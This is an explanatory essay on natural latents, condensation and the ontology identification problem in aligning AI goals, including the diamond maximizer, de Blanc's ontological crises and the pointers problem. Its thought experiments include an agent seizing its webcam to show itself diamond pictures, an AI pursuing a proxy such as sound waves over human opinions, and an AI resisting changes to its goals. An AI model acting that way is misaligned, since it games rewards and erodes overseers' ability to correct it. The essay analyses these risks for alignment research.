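Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob. Each has a probabilistic model of the same two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and explains them with latent variables. Alice wants her latent variable to be a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could work out hers, but she doesn't know which latent variable Bob uses.

The answer depends on two properties. A latent variable $M$ *mediates* between the observations if they are independent given its value:

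$$P(X_1,X_2\mid M)=P(X_1\mid M)\,P(X_2\mid M)$$

Then, once $M$ is known, one observation gives no further information about the other. For someone who doesn't know how a die is loaded, each six makes further sixes more likely. Once they know the loading, earlier rolls give them no information about later ones, so the loading mediates between the rolls.

A latent variable $R$ is *redundant* if either observation is enough to determine it:

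$$R=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of the bicycle if one can tell the colour from any single patch.

A *natural latent* has both properties. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Measuring either of two chunks of the gas gives almost exactly the same temperature, provided each contains very many particles and they are some distance apart, so temperature is redundant. Temperature also mediates, because chaotic motion wipes out other connections between the chunks, and someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about one chunk by examining the other.

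The central result is that a mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose $M$ has the value $m$, and let $p$ be the probability that $R$ then has some value $r$. Because $R$ is redundant, "$X_1$ indicates $r$" and "$X_2$ indicates $r$" are the same event, so the probability that both happen is simply $p$. But $M$ mediates, so the two observations are independent given $m$, and the probability that both happen is also $p\times p$. Hence

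$$p=p^2$$

and $p$ must be 0 or 1. Once we know $M$, no uncertainty about $R$ remains.

Wentworth and Lorell require each agent's latent variables to explain every connection between the observations, so Bob's latent variable mediates. If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is redundant, and this makes it a function of Bob's, whichever latent variable Bob uses. If Bob's is natural too, each determines the other.

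This guarantee also requires redundancy, meaning that each observation alone must determine Alice's latent variable. Bob could use the first observation, $X_1$, as his latent variable. It mediates trivially, because once $X_1$ is fixed, $X_2$ can't provide any more information about it. Alice's latent variable is then a function of Bob's only if $X_1$ alone determines hers. Bob could also use $X_2$, so $X_2$ alone must determine hers too.

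### The coin in the box again

The theorem distinguishes between the two ontologies for the box with a lid. Suppose someone makes one observation of the box on Monday and another on Tuesday, each time noting whether the lid is open and then whether there is a coin inside. Overnight, a stranger leaves the lid open or shut at random but never touches the contents.

| Latent variable | Does either day alone determine it? | Are the two days independent given it? |
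|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a coin | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the box "matched" on Monday | No, only Monday does | No |
| Monday's lid position | No, only Monday does | No |
| Monday's lid position and whether there is a coin | No, only Monday does | Yes |

Only the coin is a natural latent. An agent that thinks in terms of matching can still predict Tuesday from Monday if it tracks Monday's lid position as well as whether the box matched. Together, these determine whether there is a coin. But an agent that remembers only the coin cannot work out whether the box matched on Monday.

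This partly answers Quine. Both ontologies remain possible and make the same predictions, but one contains a variable that every adequate ontology must be able to express. The theorem allows the "matching" agent's formula for the coin to be complicated, so someone would still have to find it. Wentworth and Lorell likewise say that communicating agents have the hard task of working out which words refer to which natural latents.

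The guarantee is weak when Bob remembers everything. When a language model predicts the second half of a document, the first half affects its predictions only through the vectors the model computed from it, so those vectors mediate between the halves. If Alice's predictions match the model's, any natural latent of hers is a function of the vectors. But the vectors normally contain enough information to reconstruct the whole first half, so anything Alice can work out from that half can also be worked out from the vectors. The theorem doesn't show that the model has computed the natural latent, or that a simple probe could find it.

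Wentworth and Lorell suggest that training will tend to produce systems that represent natural latents, though this is an intuition that the theorem doesn't cover. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator contains at least as much information, so a system that has to predict some observations from others with limited memory or bandwidth should tend to represent it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that must cope with losing individual inputs should tend to track it.

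### Two thousand coin flips

Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, so the theorem needs a margin of error. Wentworth and Lorell measure it in bits. The entropy $H(R\mid M)$ is the average uncertainty about $R$ that remains when we know $M$. It is 0 if $M$ determines $R$, and 1 bit if $R$ is still as uncertain as the toss of a fair coin. If the observations are independent given $M$ to within $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits, and each observation determines $R$ to within $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, then

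$$H(R\mid M)\le \varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

In the worked example, Carol has a biased coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, which side came up more often), and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias is the mediator and $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ is 0.

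The median of the first batch is the redundant variable. The first batch determines it exactly, but the second batch occasionally gives the wrong value. Averaged over all possible biases, the uncertainty about the median that remains after seeing the second batch is 0.058 bits. Nearly all of it comes from coins that are almost fair. A batch of 1,000 flips gives the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the median is in serious doubt only if the bias lies between about 0.47 and 0.53. That range has a prior probability of 0.06, and the uncertainty there is close to 1 bit, so it contributes roughly 0.06 bits to the average.

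The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. This bound is loose: treating the two batches' errors separately halves it, because the first batch has no error. A direct calculation gives only about 0.04 bits, because the true bias predicts the first batch better than a second noisy batch does.

Neither variable in this example is a perfect natural latent. The median doesn't mediate, because two batches with a majority of heads still tend to have similar numbers of heads. The bias does mediate, but no batch determines it exactly. If Carol rounds it to one decimal place, she will usually get the same value from each batch, but that value will leave some of the connection between the batches unexplained. Rounding to three places explains more, but the last digit will often differ from batch to batch. With more flips, this tradeoff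 arises only at later decimal places, where it seldom matters. The same is true of a gas's temperature, because a gas has an enormous number of particles.

Whether a natural latent exists also depends on the choice of observations. Three individual flips of a biased coin have none, because one flip gives little information about the bias, but two large batches of flips have an approximate one. Similarly, the state of one atom isn't enough to identify it as part of a dog, because the same atom could be part of a cat. A larger piece may be enough, especially if it contains DNA. Many everyday concepts may therefore satisfy the conditions only for suitably chosen pieces, and some systems may have no suitable pieces. In the exact case, Wentworth and Lorell show that a natural latent exists only if the observations are independent given some quantity that each of them determines.

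### What the agents must already share

Alice and Bob must assign the same probabilities to the two observations, though they can disagree about everything else. The theorem's error bounds allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but not for differences in their predictions. This is a demanding condition, because a person and a language model can read the same page and have quite different expectations about the next one.

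In Ay and Löhr's terms, the theorem applies only where two Umwelten overlap. It doesn't guarantee that a concept can be translated if the concept depends on something only one agent observes. Suppose Alice has a camera and an arm but Bob has only a camera. If the lid is always shut when Bob looks, the coin is not a function of anything he observes, so it can't be a natural latent over the observations they share.

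The other agent may still have the concept. Bob might learn about the coin from a report, just as text models learn that violet looks like purple. But a report is a further observation, so the guarantee then depends on whether the reports and Alice's own observations both determine what the concept refers to. If people mention something rarely or inaccurately, a concept that is redundant across human experience may not be redundant across human writing.

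The agents must also agree on how to divide what they observe. In the box example, we divided the data by day. If we instead put both lid positions in one observation and both days' contents in the other, the coin is no longer a natural latent, even though the data are the same. The lid positions carry no information about the contents, so the two observations have nothing in common for the coin to explain.

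Wentworth's answer is that the physical world strongly favours some divisions. Because influences spread locally, an evolving creature's senses will receive nearby things together, and it would be strange for them to mix the states of five distant places into one quantity. Critics have replied that physicists often quite reasonably describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which mixes information from everywhere. The requirement may be less serious for text, because a model that reads bytes and one that reads tokens can both treat two paragraphs as two observations, even though they divide a sentence differently.

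### Do abstractions depend on who is looking?

Alfred Harwood's essay *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. For example, an agent with a colour camera may form the concept "blue", while one with a black-and-white camera may not. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis would attribute this difference to the cameras, but Harwood thinks one could remove almost any concept this way by choosing the right sensors.

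An agent's concepts also depend on its environment and its limits. Someone who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one, and a tarantula wouldn't acquire the concept of Bulgaria from lectures on Bulgarian history. Harwood argues that if the hypothesis covers only agents with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical agents have identical concepts.

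In a reply below the essay, Wentworth accepts that the agents need mostly the same environment but denies that they need similar senses. The more their senses differ, the more capable they have to be before their concepts converge. For example, people can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. This is a good answer for physics, where people could build instruments and test their theories, but it is less convincing for a system that can't choose its own observations, such as a language model during training.

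The best summary of a gas depends on how precisely an observer can measure it. With ordinary instruments, chaos makes a single particle's path unpredictable, so temperature, pressure and volume are the best summary even for someone who cares only about where that particle will be later. An observer with extremely precise measurements could predict better by using other variables. Wentworth has accepted that natural abstractions depend on the observer in this way, but he claims that capable observers extend what they can detect until their concepts largely coincide.

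### Do they depend on purposes?

In Harwood's most careful example, two agents have the same senses and limits but different goals. They play a game on a grid of 36 pixels, each black or white, and can flip one pixel at a time. Agent A scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. Agent B scores points for making the outer rim white and the inner square of 16 pixels black. If both have to use short programs, A will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", B will probably form "rim" and "middle", and neither will need the other's concepts.

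Wentworth's reply allows for this kind of case, because he restricts the prediction to agents whose goals reward general-purpose abilities and who acquire them. Narrower agents will use only some of the natural abstractions. He also accepts that a capable agent could do without them, for instance by simulating every particle, but only with an enormous amount of computation. Correct reasoning that takes little computation should use natural abstractions.

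Even with this answer, the hypothesis can still be refuted. Wentworth writes that one of the clearest things that would falsify it is a failure of sufficiently general agents to converge under different goals or pressures. He also expects the set of natural abstractions to be discrete. Agents might track a gear's speed, its temperature or both, but we shouldn't find a continuous range of agents that each track a slightly different mixture of the two. This prediction could be tested even on weak systems, but we would first need a way to tell a discrete set of concepts from a finely graded one.

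The pixel game also shows a limit of the theorem, which covers concepts that help explain connections between observations but not concepts that matter only because somebody wants something. If the pixels start out independent of one another, they have no connection for a latent variable to explain, and "top half" comes entirely from the goal. Human concepts such as "tidy" or "fair" may also come partly from what people want.

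However, a commenter on Harwood's essay points out that if A and B play on the same board, each has to understand the other's concepts to predict its moves. A language model is in this position with people, because their purposes affect much of what they write. The concept "tidy" may be useless for predicting a room without people but very useful for predicting what its owner will do or say next. This is a reason to expect a system trained on human text to learn such concepts, though it might use them only to predict people and not in its own plans.

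Harwood's example of honeybees raises the question of whether convergence means that agents already share concepts or that they can learn each other's. Bees dance to tell other bees where to find flowers, and it took people who cared about the dance years of study to understand it. Wentworth's hypothesis requires only that general-purpose agents can pick up such a concept when they need it. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if two agents don't share concepts when they meet, and people would then still have to translate between them.

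### Criticisms of the mathematics

Reviewers of Wentworth's research programme raised other objections in 2023. The main theorems then concerned infinitely large systems, whereas real abstractions occur in finite ones. Several important claims lacked proofs. The results described what information an abstraction contains but not how a network would encode it, and they depended on the choice of variables. The reviewers also worried about the lack of major experiments, although Wentworth regards the hypothesis as largely an empirical claim.

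Wentworth agreed with much of this, including the points about finite systems and encoding, and conceded that some earlier claims had been too strong. He defended the informal style, arguing that polishing the wrong definitions would waste time. He had run some fairly simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, but saw little point in larger tests before he knew what to measure. The 2025 theorem answers one of the objections, since it holds for two finite observations and has an explicit error bound. It does not resolve the problems of encoding and the choice of variables.

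A separate line of work does address encoding. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) starts from the assumption that discrete latent concepts $z_1,\dots,z_\ell$ generate both a text $x$ and the token that follows it. It then proves that the vector $f(x)$ of a model trained to predict the next token is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of those concepts:

$$f(x)\approx A\,\big[\log p(z_i\mid x)\big]_i+b$$

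Here $A$ is a fixed matrix and $b$ a fixed vector. The proof requires the possible next tokens to be sufficiently varied, and the text so far to leave almost no uncertainty about the concepts. The second condition resembles redundancy, because in both cases an observation must nearly determine the latent variable. If the conditions hold, a model's concepts are mixed together in a fairly simple way. But the result assumes that a true set of concepts lies behind the text, which Quine's problem puts in doubt. It also doesn't show that these are the concepts people would name.

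### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable shared by several observations, but an ontology contains many concepts at different levels. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) covers whole systems of concepts. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) using an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and the clerks have notebooks labelled with the questions they help to answer. For each visitor, a clerk must fetch every notebook whose label includes any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched.

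A question about fluids and a question about animal populations may both require differential equations. Copying the equations into both notebooks wastes space whenever a visitor asks both questions, so it is better to put the equations in a separate notebook labelled with both questions. Good organisation thus stores shared information separately, and these shared pieces serve as concepts.

*Elementary condensation* (Jan Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin toss selects a topic, animals or tools, and three words are then chosen from that topic. Each word is "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The topic takes one bit, and each word takes one more once the topic is fixed. The table shows how many bits a clerk has to read under three of Kirchner's filing schemes, and how many when everything is compressed into a single file.

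| Question about | Bits needed | Each word filed separately | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 | One compressed file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Only the scheme that files the topic under all three words gives the minimum for every question. Filing the topic under only words 2 and 3 fails because the file for word 1 then needs its own copy. The compressed file is as short as possible overall, but the clerk has to read all of it to answer any question. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski calls the property it lacks "local relevance", meaning that a small part of the information is enough for a typical question.

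Eisenstat's theorem concerns two people who each organise the same information perfectly. For any label, such as "words 2 and 3", everything one person has filed under that label or a broader one contains exactly the same information as everything the other has filed there. What they file under each individual label may differ, because they can distribute information differently among the broader labels. An approximate version of the theorem covers schemes that are nearly perfect.

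Natural latents are a simple case of condensation, in which one notebook carries every label and the rest contain details about single observations. Condensation also handles concepts that apply to only some of the observations, and concepts within concepts. It still requires common ground, but the agents must share a list of questions instead of observations. Demski interprets these as the questions that interest the agent, so the framework depends on the agent's purposes from the start, and the theorem doesn't cover two agents with different interests.

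According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective, because it suggests one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat is more interested in what different agents can have in common. This resembles the dispute between realists and pragmatists about what a model is for. The mathematics supports a more objective view than Eisenstat's philosophy does, though, because it gives conditions under which there is essentially one correct set of concepts for a given list of questions.

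Perfect organisation isn't always possible, even approximately. Demski adds that the theory ignores how much computation a system uses and that its rule for fetching notebooks is artificial. A real system might read a general notebook first and use it to decide what else it needs. It could then avoid sharing information between notebooks by storing a separate compressed answer to each question, unless it also had to limit its use of storage.

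Eisenstat describes some harder cases in *Research directions in condensation* (2026). One is a random walk, in which each step goes up or down by chance. One agent might summarise the walk by its position at the midpoint, then at a point within each half, and so on, while another agent might choose different points. Eisenstat expects that a few of one agent's variables would together determine each of the other's, at least approximately, and doesn't expect the two sets to correspond one to one.

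In a picture of a tree, the overall shape and the shape of one large branch aren't cleanly separate, because one needs to see the branch to know the shape of the tree. Where the world has structure at every scale, agents may therefore be able to translate each other's concepts without having the same ones, but it would take several of one agent's concepts to express one of the other's.

### Tests on real models

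Experimental work on these theories has barely begun. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an overview of the research area, estimates that the area has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. The measurements of agreement between models are relevant to the general hypothesis, but they don't test for mediation, redundancy or good filing.

Kirchner's essay is a first attempt to apply condensation to language models. Kirchner took 50,000 short pieces of text, recorded a model's internal activity at the end of each, and split that activity into features in three ways: with a sparse autoencoder, which is trained so that only a few features are active at once; with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activity varies most; and with random directions, as a control. Kirchner then turned each feature into a yes-or-no concept, filed it under the words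 it was correlated with, and calculated how many bits the resulting scheme saved.

On artificial data with seven known concepts, each present 15% of the time, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible saving. On the opening words of children's stories, it again did best, followed by principal components and then random directions, in both a small model and GPT-2 small. Its most informative feature responded to "once upon a time there was a", so it provides information about every word in the phrase.

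Principal components instead did better than the sparse autoencoder in a task where GPT-2 had to recognise which of 50 words had just been repeated. The sparse autoencoder produced features for single words, such as "gym" or "pen", and each was useful for only about 2% of the texts. Principal components divided the 50 words into large, overlapping groups, so a few of them gave more information about which word it was. The score therefore depended on whether the features suited the concept, as well as on what the model knew.

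These results show that one can calculate the score for a real model and that it gives sensible rankings on simple data. They don't yet show that different systems share concepts, because Kirchner did not test the agreement theorem itself. He proposes training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether schemes that both score well contain the same information under the same labels. Both autoencoders would be trained on activations from the same model, so even a positive result would not show that two models, or a model and a person, agree in this way.

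## Giving a machine a goal when its concepts may differ or change

Even if a human concept has a counterpart in a machine's ontology, anyone who wants the machine to act on that concept still has to find the counterpart and connect a goal to it. Researchers call this problem *ontology identification*. The connection also has to hold when the machine learns more and changes its model of the world. Most of the theory predates today's language models and deals with agents whose designers write the goal as a *utility function*, which assigns each possible state of the world a number for how desirable it is.

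### The diamond maximizer

In *Diamond maximizer*, the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) asks for a program that, given vast computing power, would create as much diamond as physically possible. Human values are complicated, but diamond has a short definition. It consists of carbon atoms (atoms with six protons) that are each covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. If nobody can write even this program, the difficulty can't come only from the complexity of human values.

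*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky founded, describes two gaps in our knowledge that make the task hard. We may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since protons consist of quarks and something else may underlie quarks. Or we may know exactly what a diamond is, but not how the agent's model represents one.

The article starts with AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its sensory inputs and rewards, and picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward. One of those programs may model the world atom by atom. But people can interpret only the program's outputs, such as its predictions of what a webcam will show, and there is no general rule for finding which parts of an arbitrary program represent diamonds. If the designers instead reward the agent for seeing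 diamonds, it can take control of the webcam and show itself pictures of them.

Suppose the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum mechanics, and allow the agent to consider only worlds made of atoms. In its models, the number 6 marks a carbon atom, and every atom has a list of the atoms it is bonded to. A short program can then count the carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. If the world really consisted of indivisible atoms, this count would measure the amount of diamond.

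In our world, the agent will meet experimental results that don't fit atomic physics. A person who wanted diamonds would decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons and keep pursuing diamonds. The agent can't do this, because its designers ruled out every model that contains nuclei. The simplest explanation left is an enormous computer, built from atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. The agent then tries to maximize diamond in the world outside this imagined computer, and it isn't clear what that would lead it to do in ours. Its predictions might be excellent throughout, just as Ay and Löhr's agent could predict its readings perfectly while being wrong about what produced them.

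### Why the obvious fixes fail

Building in today's physics instead of the physics of 1900 may not solve the problem, because physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may yet find something beneath them. Even without new physics, the goal could fail. An agent with limited computing power would think about an aeroplane's wings as wings when working out lift, and about atoms only when doing chemistry. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics, and a goal tied to the old representation would then fail. Yudkowsky knew of no formal theory of how to reason with probabilities across several levels of description, even with unlimited computing power.

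Another option is to allow the agent any model that states explicitly what causes what, in the hope that the best such model will contain diamond as a category that people can find. But the simplest model of this kind might work by simulating a quite different program, and the diamonds would then be hidden inside that program.

Even if the designers can read the agent's model of the world, they still have to find the diamonds in it. They could search for things that are each bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron, but only if they can guess how the agent will represent atoms and bonds. They could instead show the agent photographs of diamonds and define diamond as whatever caused the photographs, but a photograph has many causes, including the camera. Arbital also describes a stranger problem, in which a distant superintelligence could run so many simulations of a very advanced agent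 that the agent would think it was probably in one. The most likely cause of its photographs would then be whatever the superintelligence chose.

An agent in doubt could ask its programmers, but it first has to identify them, and if its definition of a programmer involves carbon atoms, it faces the original problem again.

A successful translation can also require a value judgment. Once an agent learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, but someone who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have specified that. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. We can learn which brain areas and abilities chimpanzees share with us and still disagree about how much we should care about them.

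### Carrying a goal from one model to another

The diamond maximizer fails because it can't replace its model of the world. An agent that can replace its model may face what Peter de Blanc calls an ontological crisis (*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, 2011). The designers defined its goal in terms of the old model, and the goal may have no clear meaning in the new one. Defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same, would avoid the crisis, but de Blanc rejects this because designers care about changes in the world and not about the inputs themselves.

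His method applies to models with a finite number of states. In each model, an action $x$ moves the world from one state to another with certain probabilities, which form a matrix $T^x$. Each state also produces sensor readings with certain probabilities, which form a matrix $A$. The aim is to find a map $\phi$ that gives, for each state $j$ of the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state $i$ of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average value of its old counterparts:

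$$U_{\text{new}}(j)=\sum_i \phi_{ij}\,U_{\text{old}}(i)$$

To find $\phi$, de Blanc looks for a second map, $\psi$, from the old model to the new one. Together, the maps should let either model stand in for the other. If you translate a new state into the old model, take an action there and translate the result back, you should get what the new model predicts for that action. The sensor readings should match as well. The best pair of maps minimizes

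$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi\big)+D\big(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi\big)+\sum_x D\big(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi\big)+D\big(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi\big)$$

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over all states. (The paper prints an extra matrix in each sensor term, but the matrices have the right sizes only in the form given here.)

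In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The table shows the best result of ten runs, and the values the same map would give for a different goal, standing on the second of the four old squares.

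| New square | Old counterpart | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old square 2 | Chance of returning to itself after translation to the old model and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The original goal carries over as hoped, and the agent still wants to stand at the right end. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This isn't true of the new model's middle square, which ends up as one of its neighbours about 72% of the time. Some loss is unavoidable there because the old model has no middle square.

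The loss would matter for an agent whose goal was old square 2. The agent would give the middle square half the value of new square 2, which may or may not be what the designers want. Nobody can determine that from the structure of the two corridors, just as nobody can determine from the number of neutrons whether carbon-14 should count.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and presents it as a way to open the subject. The method takes too much computation for large models, and it doesn't cover continuous models, time steps of different lengths, or new sensors and actuators. It also relies on the two models having similar structures, which de Blanc expects because both describe the same reality. That expectation is reasonable for two models of a corridor, but much less certain when a model based on quantum fields replaces one based on atoms.

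Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that several different problems share this name. Some arise when a model becomes more detailed, as with the corridor. Others arise when the context changes but the level of detail stays the same. For instance, pointing a finger is harmless in one culture and very rude in another. A goal may also refer to something that doesn't exist, as when someone with no sister tells a system to find their sister.

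### The pointers problem

Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) is about goals that may refer to nothing. In de Blanc's example, one agent has both models and a written goal, whereas here a machine has to help a person whose model of the world it can't inspect. What the person values depends mostly on latent variables in that model, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings, rather than on the light that reaches their eyes. People also care about how things really are, so someone who wants strangers to be happy wouldn't be satisfied with a false belief that they are, even if they would never meet the strangers and find out.

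But these latent variables have a definite meaning only within the person's model. For example, someone might want actual ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a machine should do to help. The *pointers problem* is to work out what, if anything, in the world or in another agent's model corresponds to a person's latent variables, and what "corresponds" means.

Wentworth shows how a machine can learn the wrong goal from people's reactions. Suppose it shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but few of the pictures show any sign of it. The person gives a low rank to the worlds where news reports show mass graves, but doesn't notice the genocide in the others. The machine may then conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news.

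Asking people about the machine's actions instead doesn't help much, because they can't foresee all the consequences and their model of the world may be wrong. The action may not even fit into their model, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit into a premodern thinker's. Observing what people do can also fail to reveal what they value. If nothing I do can affect a certain stranger, my choices can't show how much I value that stranger's happiness.

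If the machine uses the person's model, it inherits the person's mistakes, but if it uses a better model of its own, the things the person cares about may not be defined in that model.

The dilemma is less severe for some concepts than for others. Trees recur across the Earth, and examining one tells you something about the next, so Wentworth expects that even an alien could recognise the pattern. For natural latents, the theorem in the previous section guarantees a counterpart under certain conditions, but it doesn't identify which of the machine's variables the person has in mind. It also doesn't cover concepts such as ghosts.

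### An AI that thinks in quantum fields

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth suggests that he and Yudkowsky disagree about AI risk mainly because Yudkowsky expects the natural abstraction hypothesis to fail. If it failed completely, a machine could not reliably follow instructions, because it would have no faithful version of the concepts in them. A machine with the goal of keeping humans around would apply its own concept of "human", and might replace us with something that fit that concept but required fewer resources. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10–20%.

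A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* asked how a system could be so capable and still lack our concepts, given that language models can already discuss them. Wentworth replied with a thought experiment about an AI that models the world directly as quantum fields. Its model contains people, and therefore whatever goes on in their heads, but the AI doesn't use human concepts in its own thinking. It can hold a conversation by calculating which sounds from its loudspeaker will lead to the outcome it wants. But someone who wanted to give it a goal would have to specify that goal in terms of quantum fields.

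The commenter asked why this would matter if the AI could still do what people asked, such as improving a company in a way they would accept. Wentworth answered that the AI would pursue its own representation of the goal, and that its concepts of "company" and "accept" might differ from ours in unfamiliar situations. The commenter replied that the AI could easily work out what people would call "the company" and what they would accept.

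This reply is weaker where there is nobody whose reactions the AI can predict. Suppose a training procedure rewards the AI for matching a philosopher's spoken judgments. The AI might learn to predict the sound waves in one part of the philosopher's room. While the philosopher is there talking, this works as well as tracking the philosopher's opinions. When the philosopher leaves, the sound waves no longer reflect those opinions, but the AI may still act on its predictions of the sound waves. Good performance in training can't rule this out, because the sound waves always matched the opinions during training.

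The thought experiment shows that a system can predict people very well without thinking in human concepts, but not that this is likely. No real computer could simulate the world in such detail, and Wentworth says he doesn't expect a strong AI to work this way. A system with limited computing power needs to summarize, and its summaries may resemble our concepts. Another commenter still expects them to differ, arguing that any system that predicts much more accurately than people will need different concepts. Such a system could still understand ours as part of a flawed theory that people hold, just as a modern physicist can understand an ancient theory of motion without using it.

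### Where mismatch seems most likely

Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth is more moderate than the thought experiment. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less agreement on concepts about possible actions, and least on those that depend on how the thinker works. "Easy to understand", for instance, depends on how much effort something takes, and an AI may have nothing like effort. He thinks human values depend heavily on such concepts, as does *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

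Other commenters replied that a system that predicts people well should also represent their values, just as it would need the concept "tidy". Wentworth later took a position between the two. He thought "easy for a human to understand" may be a natural concept for anything that models humans, but he doesn't expect an AI to use it in its own thinking as a human does. Yudkowsky suspected that he disagreed with others more about whether machine learning can reliably direct an AI towards any intended goal, even if the AI's ontology contains a good counterpart to that goal. Wentworth also doubts that it can.

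According to another comment, a machine that shared none of our concepts couldn't learn from our books or equations, so it would have to rediscover science by slow experiment. Language models do learn from those books, and the studies of everyday objects found that models sort such objects much as people do. A language model's concepts are therefore unlikely to be entirely foreign, but they may still differ from ours in particular areas, including the ones Yudkowsky names.

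Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found signs of such a difference in a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In deeper layers, accuracy fell to 50–65%, which the researchers interpret as a drift towards alien representations. A simpler explanation could be that the deeper layers, which have to choose a move, discard a description of the position that they no longer need, even if the network used it earlier.

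### Sharing a concept and valuing it

A machine can share a human concept without sharing human goals. Two chess opponents have the same concept of checkmate, but each wants to checkmate the other. Understanding the concept better makes each a more dangerous opponent and doesn't bring their goals closer. Similarly, a machine could have a perfect concept of human happiness and use it only to predict what people will buy.

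Wentworth argued in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that any sufficiently good model of the world must contain human values somewhere, but that the hard part is pointing to them within the model. He still opened the piece by putting the chance that ordinary progress in deep learning would lead to aligned AI at only about 10%. Evidence that language models share our concepts therefore gives us reason to hope that we can state a goal to them, but much less reason to think they will adopt it.

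### Goals that nobody writes down

De Blanc's method needs an old model, a new model and a utility function. Developers of a language model have none of these in explicit form. They adjust the network's parameters until its outputs improve. Any goals the network acquires result from this process, so there is no explicit goal code, such as a count of carbon atoms, that would stop working if the network's model of physics changed.

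The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised an objection of this kind in the comments on Arbital's article. He thought the difficulty came largely from the diamond example, which encourages people to specify a model of the world and then say what diamond is within it. A system that learns what "programmer" means from experience can use the same learning process to update that concept when it learns new physics. This fits language models well, because they have read about diamonds as jewels, as carbon crystals and as problems in quantum chemistry. Discovering that atoms have parts would barely change their concept of a diamond.

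Alex Turner's essay *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes how training might give an AI a goal about diamonds. The AI first learns about the world from data that include many diamonds, then controls a robot that earns a reward for approaching one. The trainers sometimes swap the diamond for another object and penalize the robot for approaching that. Turner expects the network to start basing its decisions on the concept of diamond it already has. It would then seek out typical diamonds without anyone having to define how pure a diamond must be. Turner aims for an AI that makes a lot of diamonds, which he considers much more realistic than one that maximizes them.

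Nobody has carried out this plan, and Nate Soares argues in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022) that it would probably fail. The AI might come to value glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds. It would also pick up goals unrelated to diamonds, such as understanding the world, and might favor those when it reflected on its conflicting goals. Turner agrees that the AI would acquire other goals and that the concern about reflection is legitimate. But he thinks fairly simple adjustments to the training could produce a strong enough interest in diamonds, and that an AI with such an interest would avoid changes that led to fewer diamonds.

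Turner also leaves open a question like de Blanc's. Suppose the AI values being near diamonds and thinks of itself as a robot, then discovers that it is a program running on many computers in a server farm. What should "near" mean now? An ontological crisis can evidently occur without a written goal, and it may be harder to resolve, because the designers don't know exactly which goal they are trying to preserve.

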